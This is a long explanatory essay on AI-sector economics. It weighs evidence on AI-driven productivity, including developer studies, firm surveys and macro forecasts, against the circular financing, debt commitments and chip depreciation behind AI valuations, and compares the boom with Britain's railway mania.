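The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947. According to Reuters, it stayed at roughly 60% to 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports a similar decline in a second measure.

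Someone who believes that AI is replacing workers would expect this, but the labour share can fall for other reasons. Jared Bernstein's newsletter, econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a formula:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay including benefits rose by 4.2%, consumer prices by about 3.5% and productivity by 2.4%. The formula gives a 1.7% fall in the labour share, or about 0.9 percentage points from a level near 53%. Much of this fall is due to inflation. If prices had risen by 2% and nothing else had changed, the labour share would hardly have moved. The measured change also depends on the prices of what firms sell, which may rise more slowly than consumer prices.

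Bernstein also draws on research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on how tax rules changed the way business owners pay themselves. A doctor who owns a practice can take the same income as salary or as profit, and changes to the tax code have made profit more attractive. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the labour share to this relabelling, which leaves about two-thirds to explain. Economists often blame globalisation and the growing power of very large firms, according to S&P Global (2026). International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) adds weaker bargaining power and automation.

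All of these causes predate 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the gains behind today's record profit margins come mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter cost control and capital spending. If he is right, the low labour share is poor evidence that AI is replacing workers. But the low share does show that owners can collect most of the gains from higher productivity for years, which investors in AI are counting on.

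### From faster work to finished products

Studies of individual firms and workers can detect productivity effects that national figures are too noisy to show. Software is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues check before accepting. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also grew larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

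To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers' output in the same month. By this comparison, AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and could be due to better models or something unrelated. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Gains were 44% in newer parts of the company's code and a statistically insignificant 12% in code from before 2022. Developers chose how much to use AI, so some of the heavy users' gain may be because they were already more productive.

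The company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. These conditions were nearly ideal, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound.

Monthly spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending replaced spending on Cursor, another tool, which the company phased out. Even so, an AI supplier's revenue from a customer can grow many times faster than the customer's output.

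Human review did not keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, although software faults can take years to emerge.

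Nobody at that company measured whether customers received more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers who publish work on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of all the tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

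| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far above 30%.

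The gap can arise because writing code is only part of making a product. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to finish a product, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, checking it and releasing it. If AI makes the writing 2.4 times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to about 17, and the whole product takes 77 hours. The team finishes 30% more products, as in the study. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the product would still take 60 hours, and the team could finish only 67% more. Economists call the remaining human steps weak links. Demirer and colleagues estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, firms would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of human effort.

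The number of new apps rose in three of four online stores, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people take time to find good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out the software that firms write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

If these results apply to the company that He and colleagues studied, they limit how much AI suppliers can charge. Suppose a developer who costs $200,000 a year produces 46% more code with AI, the study's central estimate. If only about a fifth of that gain reaches finished products, as on GitHub, it is worth about $20,000 a year. The AI costs about $10,000, so the supplier takes half the gain and the employer keeps the other half, before paying for extra review. Suppliers in that position have little room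 to raise prices unless more of the code becomes useful software.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial by the research organisation METR, developers using AI thought they had worked 20% faster but had taken 19% longer, as Quartz (2026) reports. The trial used tools from early 2025. METR has since found some evidence of a speed-up with newer tools, but considers it unreliable.

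### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and colleagues, reports the largest recent survey of firms, covering almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

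The US Census Bureau's estimate of AI use is much lower, at about 18% of American firms in late 2025, partly because the bureau counts a corner shop the same as a large company.

Both surveys came before most of Anthropic's revenue growth, so the low effects they report may already be out of date. The METR trial also suggests that executives may misjudge the effect of AI in either direction. Administrative records avoid that problem, and Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers with their employers' pay records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had not changed measurably two years after ChatGPT came out.

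The executives who forecast a productivity gain of half a point a year are among the people who would have to buy the AI, and their forecast is far below the roughly two points that $1.5 trillion of AI revenue would require.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists have a rule for converting savings on particular tasks into growth for a whole country:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's costs that the tasks make up × share of those costs saved

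If AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%, and that task accounts for 2% of all costs in the economy, total productivity rises by 0.6%.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule to forecast AI's effect on productivity. He took from earlier research that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, and that firms would find it worth using in 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. From experiments with writers and customer-service staff he took a 27% saving on labour. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a 0.7% gain in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour or capital can't explain) over ten years, or 0.07% a year. He considered even this too high, because the remaining tasks would be harder for AI to learn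 than those in the experiments.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same rule later in 2024 but read the evidence on exposure, adoption and savings more generously. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years once most firms had adopted it. The second and third rows below use illustrative inputs to show how much the answer depends on them.

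| Case | Tasks AI can help with | Of those, tasks where firms use it | Cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Wider use | 40% | 60% | 15% | 3.6% |
| Wider use, larger savings | 40% | 60% | 30% | 7.2% |

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 23% came from a study of when automating visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, was worth the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has since fallen 13-fold a year. AI can also now complete whole assignments that no chatbot could attempt in 2024. His assumed 27% saving on labour has held up better. It looks low next to the gains in writing code, but it is close to the 30% rise in software releases.

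The productivity figures since 2024 don't show which of these forecasts is right. The effect Acemoglu forecasts, 0.07 percentage points a year, is smaller than the Bureau's revisions to its past estimates. Growth of 2.4% fits both his forecast and Aghion and Bunel's, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI.

The rule can understate AI's gains because it covers only existing tasks, leaving out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper office work. It can also overstate them because it works only for small changes. Once a task is nearly free, further savings on it are worth almost nothing, and the other tasks limit output, as the 60 human hours do in the software team's product. If AI did a fifth of all work at no cost and firms could not rearrange the rest, output per hour would rise by 25% but no further.

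### Why the gains may be hidden or late

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain weak productivity figures in the early years of a major technology with what they call the productivity J-curve. Firms have to redesign work, train people and organise their data to use the technology well, but statisticians count little of this investment as output.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $20 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year rebuilding its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $18 million. Measured productivity drops by 10% because the new procedures don't count as output. The next year all 100 employees return to their usual jobs and sales reach $23 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than at the start. "The Productivity J-Curve" describes this pattern, in which official figures understate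 progress at first and overstate it later. It estimates that counting such hidden investment related to computers and software would have made total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

The J-curve might describe AI well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers' workload doubled while managers rebuilt the checking process, and no statistic recorded this work as investment. But official productivity growth hasn't dipped, so either the hidden investment is still small or something else is raising productivity. Supporters of the theory can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing number unless they state when the curve should turn up.

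Electricity took about forty years to produce large productivity gains in American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them build on one storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building. In the 1920s total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, and David credited electric motors with about half of the acceleration.

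Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% from then until 2004, once firms had reorganised their work around cheap computers and networks. Growth then fell back to its old pace. Anyone who assumed in 2000 that the faster growth was permanent would have been badly wrong, so even a clear surge from AI would not guarantee the growth in the 2030s on which the prices depend.

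Firms can adopt AI without new buildings or even new computers, so they should need less time than factory owners did. The company with the doubling target reached it in ten months. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan nevertheless argue, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Programmers can test code immediately, for example, but an insurer may find out only years later that AI has been settling claims badly.

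The same company's records contain some evidence against them. Within a year, its managers moved much of the checking from people to other AI systems, with no visible rise in faults. If AI can take over the weak links as well, gains that have stopped at an early stage could pass through quickly.

Investors can lose a lot from a delay even if the gains arrive in full. Anthropic's selling price of about $1.5 trillion made sense if the company earned $97 billion a year by 2031. At a 10% discount rate, reaching those earnings five years late would reduce the company's value today to $930 billion, and reaching them ten years late would reduce it to $580 billion.

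### Telling a delay from an absence

If the productivity gains are only delayed, they should appear in parts of the economy before they appear in the national figures. Productivity should grow faster in industries that use AI heavily, such as software, finance and customer support, than in hotels and construction, and faster among early adopters than late ones. The thresholds below are rough judgements.

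| Figure | Points to a delay | Points to an absence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software releases per developer using AI | Well above 30% and rising | Still about 30% | End of 2027 |
| Use of new apps | Rises with their number | Flat | End of 2027 |
| Growth in output per hour in industries that use AI most | A point or more faster than in others, compared with before 2022 | No change in the gap | 2028, when figures for 2027 are out |
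| Firms reporting higher productivity because of AI | Most of those using it | Still a small minority | Early 2029, three years after *Firm Data on AI* |
| Three-year growth in output per hour | Above 3% a year | About 2% a year | Early 2029 |

The software figures should come first because autonomous coding agents spread only from mid-2025, and code written with them may take months to reach users. If releases are still up by only 30% at the end of 2027, a lag will no longer be a good explanation for the small increase.

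National figures will take years to show whether productivity is rising as the prices assume, because growth in output per hour commonly swings by a percentage point or so from one year to the next. An extra 1.9 points a year, which the prices seem to need, would stand out clearly within three years. A gain of 0.68 points, as Aghion and Bunel estimate, would take about nine years to detect with reasonable confidence, and Acemoglu's 0.07 about 800. If the figures show no faster growth by 2029, that would therefore be strong evidence that the prices assume too much, but almost no evidence that AI fails to raise productivity. The large cloud companies write off AI chips over about five years, so gains that appear only after 2031 would come too late to pay for the chips they bought in 2026.

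## How far AI companies finance one another's growth

If the productivity gains arrive late, customers pay part of the cost of this year's chips, rent and salaries, and investors, lenders and suppliers pay the rest. Supporters of the fair-price view take the rapid growth of AI revenue as a sign of lasting demand. Supporters of the speculation view think part of that revenue exists only because hopeful investors funded the customers, and that it will disappear when those investors lose hope.

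### One deal, dollar by dollar

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a chip maker buys $10 of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $10 on chips that cost $4 to make.

| Step | Chip maker's cash | Chip maker's reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in the lab | −$10 | $0 |
| Sells chips to the lab | +$10 | +$10 |
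| Pays to make the chips | −$4 | −$4 |
| Total | −$4 | +$6 |

The chip maker reports a profit of $6 although it has $4 less in the bank. The accounts can still be correct, because it also owns $10 of the lab's shares. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost it $4 to make for a stake in the lab.

If investors expect the same sale every year and pay 25 times profit, they will value the chip maker at $150 more, though the deal has made it at most $6 richer. If the lab fails, the chip maker writes off its $10 stake, which turns the $6 profit into a $4 loss. It also loses the extra $150 in market value, because the lab will buy no more chips.

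Suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend money to car buyers. A chip maker may be a better judge of an AI lab than a bank. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising startup that is also its customer. American accounting rules also limit abuse. A seller that pays a customer more than the value of what it gets in return has to subtract the excess from its revenue. If a chip maker pays $10 for a lab's shares that are worth only $7, and the lab spends the $10 on chips that cost $4 to make, the chip maker should report $7 of revenue and $3 of profit. But a private lab's shares have no market price, so an auditor has little to check the $10 against.

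Whether the deal was sound depends on how the lab pays for its next chips. If its customers pay it $12 for what the first chips produce, it can buy the next ones without help, but if they pay $3, somebody has to invest again. Until the lab runs out of money, the chip maker's sales look the same in both cases.

The supplier's losses also come all at once, because when a customer gets into trouble, the shares and loans the supplier holds in it lose value just as its orders dry up. The International Monetary Fund called this "wrong-way risk" in October 2026. Francis (2026), whose website *Is there an AI bubble?* maps such deals, quotes the warning.

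### The main deals of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed repeatedly. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips (Bloomberg, quoted in Smith, 2025, *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*). This was only a letter of intent, and by February Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling it "never a commitment". *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026) describes a later plan, reported in July, for Nvidia to guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee for $105 billion. Headlines about such deals can overstate the money involved several times over.

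A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing at first. Nvidia promises to pay OpenAI's rent if OpenAI can't, so the landlord can borrow based on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's.

Anthropic's deals are easier to follow because its amended prospectus gives minimum payments, which Sean (2026) sets out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. *Meet the father of Claude*, from inter.capital, gives the terms of Amazon's investment, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) gives the terms of Microsoft's and Nvidia's.

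| Supplier | What it offers the lab | What the lab buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Guarantee of $105 billion of rent | OpenAI leases data centres that use Nvidia chips |
| AMD | Rights to up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each | OpenAI buys AMD chips that draw six gigawatts of power |
| Amazon | $13 billion invested, up to $20 billion more if milestones are met | Anthropic buys at least $110.0 billion of cloud services by April 2036 |
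| Alphabet | $10 billion invested in 2026, after earlier investments | Anthropic buys at least $121.3 billion of cloud services by July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion of investment | Anthropic buys at least $44.9 billion of Microsoft's cloud services by June 2033 |
| Broadcom | Guarantee of $29 billion of debt | Anthropic leases Google chips that Broadcom helps to make |

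If Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that would cover 30% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Baker argues that a substantial part of the money Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet comes from those two companies, directly or indirectly. The direct part is now small, since the two invested $15 billion in 2026, less than the $17.0 billion that Anthropic's customers paid it in the third quarter alone. The indirect part is harder to measure, because an investment from Amazon or Alphabet also persuades other investors that a lab is safe to invest in.

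The sums are larger at Nvidia. By 26 July 2026 it owned $99 billion of shares in its customers, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Even if the whole $92 billion increase had been new money and had all come back as chip orders, those orders would equal about a quarter of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly pace. The true fraction is lower, because some of the increase must come from rising share prices. Huang denied in September that the deals were circular, saying that Nvidia puts in a little money and gets a lot back. That doesn't answer the critics, because much of the money Nvidia gets back may come from other investors.

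Suppliers' investments in labs also raise their profits without their selling anything. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because its Anthropic shares rose in value. Amazon's stake of nearly 15% was worth about $240 billion at the 3 December share price, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would now cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper.

### What the labs owe and what they earn

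OpenAI has published no accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited 2025 statement, and the Financial Times verified it. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. It paid about half of those costs to Microsoft, an investor and its largest supplier of computing. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, supplied about 9% of OpenAI's revenue, so most of its sales were to outsiders.

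| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $34.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Share of costs that revenue covered | 38% | 97% |

By this measure, investors paid for most of OpenAI's growth in 2025, while Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its spending. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because its figures are older, and its annualised revenue has since reached about $50 billion.

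In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than 100 times its revenue that year. That total included plans such as the Nvidia letter of intent, so OpenAI did not legally owe the full amount.

The first version of Anthropic's prospectus, in October, listed about $637 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. The second version, a week later, listed $895.4 billion, and the third, on 10 November, listed $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest falls due from 2031 to 2045.

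Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic therefore has to pay about $117 billion a year. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times October's annualised figure of $81 billion. Anthropic could easily afford this if its revenue were on its way to the $387 billion that its selling price requires. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, the payments would exceed it.

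Google and Amazon have protected themselves against that outcome. If Anthropic uses only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it still has to pay the remaining $30 billion. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but otherwise can't reduce its commitment to Microsoft unless Microsoft breaks the contract. SpaceX's contract is much looser. Anthropic may pay it up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, as Fried notes. Some headline totals therefore include money that Anthropic could avoid paying. Kahn's total for the four largest cloud deals, for example, includes the full $120.5 billion.

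Anthropic's customers have signed contracts worth $13.8 billion, or one dollar for every $65 that Anthropic has promised to others. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to firms that commit to minimum spending over several years.

Dario Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic must order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. Ordering too little sends customers to rivals, and ordering too much could leave the company with bills it can't pay. He said the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, which is slower than in about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers possible.

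Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. The November share sales raised about $107 billion more. Together, these funds would cover the commitments for about two and a half years with no revenue and no other spending. Most of the risk to Anthropic therefore lies in the late 2020s.

The commitments also affect how investors value the cloud companies, which report a backlog, the value of services that customers have ordered but not yet received. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon make up about 19% of the $578 billion backlog at Amazon's cloud business. An investor who values both companies on the assumption that Anthropic succeeds is relying on that assumption twice.

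### What annualised revenue leaves out

Labs usually announce annualised revenue. Accounting rules don't define it, and companies calculate it in different ways, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out. When sales are rising fast, annualised revenue is much higher than what a company has earned. The table compares the revenue Anthropic has announced with the revenue in its accounts. Sources for the announcements include Futurum Group and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

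| Announcement | Annualised revenue | Last full quarter's revenue, times four |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $30 billion | $19 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $65 billion | $46 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | $68 billion |

The gap between the columns shrank from 59% to 20% as Anthropic's growth slowed. All of these figures are correct, but a valuation can look very different depending on which one an investor uses. A price of $2 trillion is about 43 times the annualised revenue Anthropic announced in May and 25 times the October figure.

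Annualised revenue can also understate future revenue. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue over the next nine months was $33.2 billion. The measure misleads most when growth reverses. If a lab normally sells $1 billion a month and one customer pays an extra $500 million for a single large job, its annualised revenue rises from $12 billion to $18 billion, even though nobody has promised to order another job like it.

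### From cash to borrowing

For years the large cloud companies paid for data centres out of their own cash. *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in the year, mostly on AI data centres. Later forecasts put the total at $777 billion. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March to help pay for the roughly $200 billion it planned to spend. In June Alphabet, which planned to spend up to $190 billion, said it would raise $80 billion by selling shares.

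A company that pays cash can stop building when demand weakens, but a borrower has to keep paying interest. Lenders also charge weaker companies higher rates. Oracle recently paid up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion, while the American government pays roughly 5%.

More of the borrowing now takes place outside the cloud companies. A developer might set up a separate company to build a $10 billion data centre, with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion that the new company borrows. A cloud company agrees to rent the building for 15 years once it is finished. It also promises to make up the difference if the building later sells for less than $6 billion, so it would pay $2 billion if the building sold for $4 billion. The lenders rely on these promises, but the cloud company shows no debt for the project. The rent becomes a liability on its balance sheet only when the lease begins, and most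 of the guarantee appears only in the notes to its accounts.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, first examined such arrangements closely in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed found that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start. They had also taken on more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not they use the service. By comparison, the Fed governor Michael Barr expected their ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

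Adding the $3 trillion to the debt would exaggerate what the companies owe. The figure is the most they could ever have to pay, so it would include $6 billion for the guarantee in the data-centre example even if the building held its value. It also includes distant payments without discounting them. Many of the leases will also bring in revenue, provided customers want the computing.

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI and other advanced computing by October 2026, five times as much as in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the bonds that financially strong companies outside finance sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. More than $1.1 trillion of it is outstanding in public markets. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other nonbank lenders, adds an unknown amount.

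Life insurers, private credit funds and funds that buy high-risk bonds have taken on the riskier data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. That total includes sound loans to profitable companies, so most of it isn't at risk from a fall in AI spending. Barr worries that investors don't know who would bear the losses, which could make them sell more widely when they become pessimistic.

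Nvidia and other chip designers often guarantee the value of used chips so that AI firms can borrow against them, and many also invest in those firms. According to *美联储重磅报告* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, this could expose the designers to a downturn far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. A slump would lower the price of used chips just as the borrowers ran short of money, and the designers would have to pay on many guarantees at once.

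The European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that AI share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. In September and October, the Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms, and 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Some of them meant high share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't measure fear of AI debt alone.

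### How the life of a chip changes profit

When a company buys chips, it spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. If it buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it reports a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects them to last three years, it reports $20 billion a year. A company that earns $30 billion before this cost would report a profit of $20 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second. At 25 times profit, it would be valued $250 billion higher in the first case, though it paid the same for the chips.

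The longer life moves some of the cost to later years without reducing the total, as the following table shows for a company that buys $60 billion of chips every year.

| Year | Yearly cost if chips last six years | Yearly cost if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $60 billion |
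| 5 | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $60 billion |

From year six the two costs are equal, so the assumed life matters most while a company is rapidly expanding its spending, as the large cloud companies are now. If they spend half of their $777 billion on chips, assuming the chips last six years instead of three cuts the reported cost of one year's purchases by about $65 billion a year for the first three years.

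Companies disagree about how long the equipment lasts. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. In November 2025 Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

A chip is worth using, even long after newer ones appear, as long as customers pay more for its output than it costs to run. The scarcity of computing in 2026 has kept older chips useful, which supports the longer estimates of chip life. But a data centre has a fixed supply of power, so if a new chip does four times as much work with the same electricity, the owner may gain by replacing an old chip that still covers its running costs. If computing became plentiful, rents would also fall and old chips would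 be worth less. A company that had assumed its chips would last six years, but had to scrap them after three, would report the remaining $30 billion of their cost as an immediate loss.

Investors can avoid the problem by looking at free cash flow, which subtracts the full price of chips when a company buys them. But this measure can make a healthy company look bad while it is expanding, because new chips bring in revenue over several years. A good valuation needs a forecast of how long the chips will earn money, whichever figure it starts from.

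### The case that demand is real

Most of the money Anthropic spends now comes from sources other than its investors. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 in the past year, and about 250 had paid more than $10 million, according to Rijo. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which are mostly channels for sales to other businesses.

This evidence is limited because some of the labs' customers are young software firms that also spend investors' money. Even a customer independent of a lab's suppliers can stop buying when its funding runs out.

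Supporters of the fair-price view also point out that the data centres are full, and a shortage of this kind is hard to fake. Anthropic probably would not have paid so much for short-notice computing in the third quarter if it had spare capacity. Microsoft has told investors that some of the computing power it rents is arriving late.

A full data centre shows only that somebody is paying for the computing. Serving customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, and a lab can cut its development work if investors become less patient.

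The other common reply is that the large cloud companies have a lot of operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before it buys equipment. According to the Fed, this meant they had less need to borrow than their spending would suggest, at least until 2026. It also makes them much safer than young firms that depend on loans, such as CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. CoreWeave's shares have fallen for months, Tangermann (2026) reports in *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*. But Alphabet and Meta earn most of their cash from advertising. Their cash flow shows that they could absorb the losses if they are wrong about AI, but it is little evidence of whether AI's customers will keep paying.

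Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and Baker expects demand for the company's chips to drop sharply if the next chief executive is less willing to finance customers. This may soon allow a better test of whether customers need that financing. If Nvidia cuts back its investments and guarantees and its sales hold up, its customers were able to pay for the chips without its help.

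## What happened in earlier technology booms

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers financed their customers, and when they stopped, their sales collapsed. People who worry about AI cite that crash most often, followed by Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. Fewer remember that AI had a smaller boom in the 1980s.

### Britain's railway mania

By the early 1840s, Britain's first main railway lines had outcompeted stagecoaches, and some paid shareholders 10% a year on the original share price, while government bonds paid little more than 3%. Promoters promised similar returns on new lines. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage approved each year is a good measure of the excitement. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives 91 miles for 1843, 805 for 1844, 2,700 for 1845 and 4,538 for 1846.

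Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. They usually paid for shares in instalments. A buyer might put down £5 for a £50 share and owe the other £45, which the company would demand as it built the line. A £5 rise in the share price doubled the buyer's money. Anyone who still held the share when the company demanded the rest had to pay, even if the price had fallen.

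Because of these delayed payments, construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. It was about £44 million that year, compared with a total government budget of about £50 million. Odlyzko adds that the railway companies then had about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers. He estimated that the mania's total cost, as a share of the economy, was equivalent to about $4 trillion in the United States in 2010. American output has roughly doubled since, so the equivalent today would be over $8 trillion, about ten times what the large cloud companies are expected to spend in 2026.

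Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, according to *Boom and Bust* (2020), a history of bubbles by William Quinn and John Turner. Prices fell gradually over those years, and the companies kept building because only a finished line could earn anything.

Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. She wrote in late 1849 that they had originally cost £50, had once risen to £120, had paid 10% for some years, and now stood at £20. Someone who bought at the top had lost 83%. Yet the top price doesn't look extreme relative to the dividend. A 10% dividend on £50 is £5 a year, so the buyer paid 24 times the dividend. In the formula P = D/(r − g), P is the price, D is the dividend, r is the return the buyer wants, and g is the dividend's growth rate. A buyer who wanted 6% a year needed the dividend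 to grow by only 1.8% a year. The mistake was expecting the £5 to last. With an expected dividend of £1.20 and no growth, the same formula gives a price of £20. Part of the £5 had never been profit, because the company's chairman, George Hudson, had paid dividends out of shareholders' capital.

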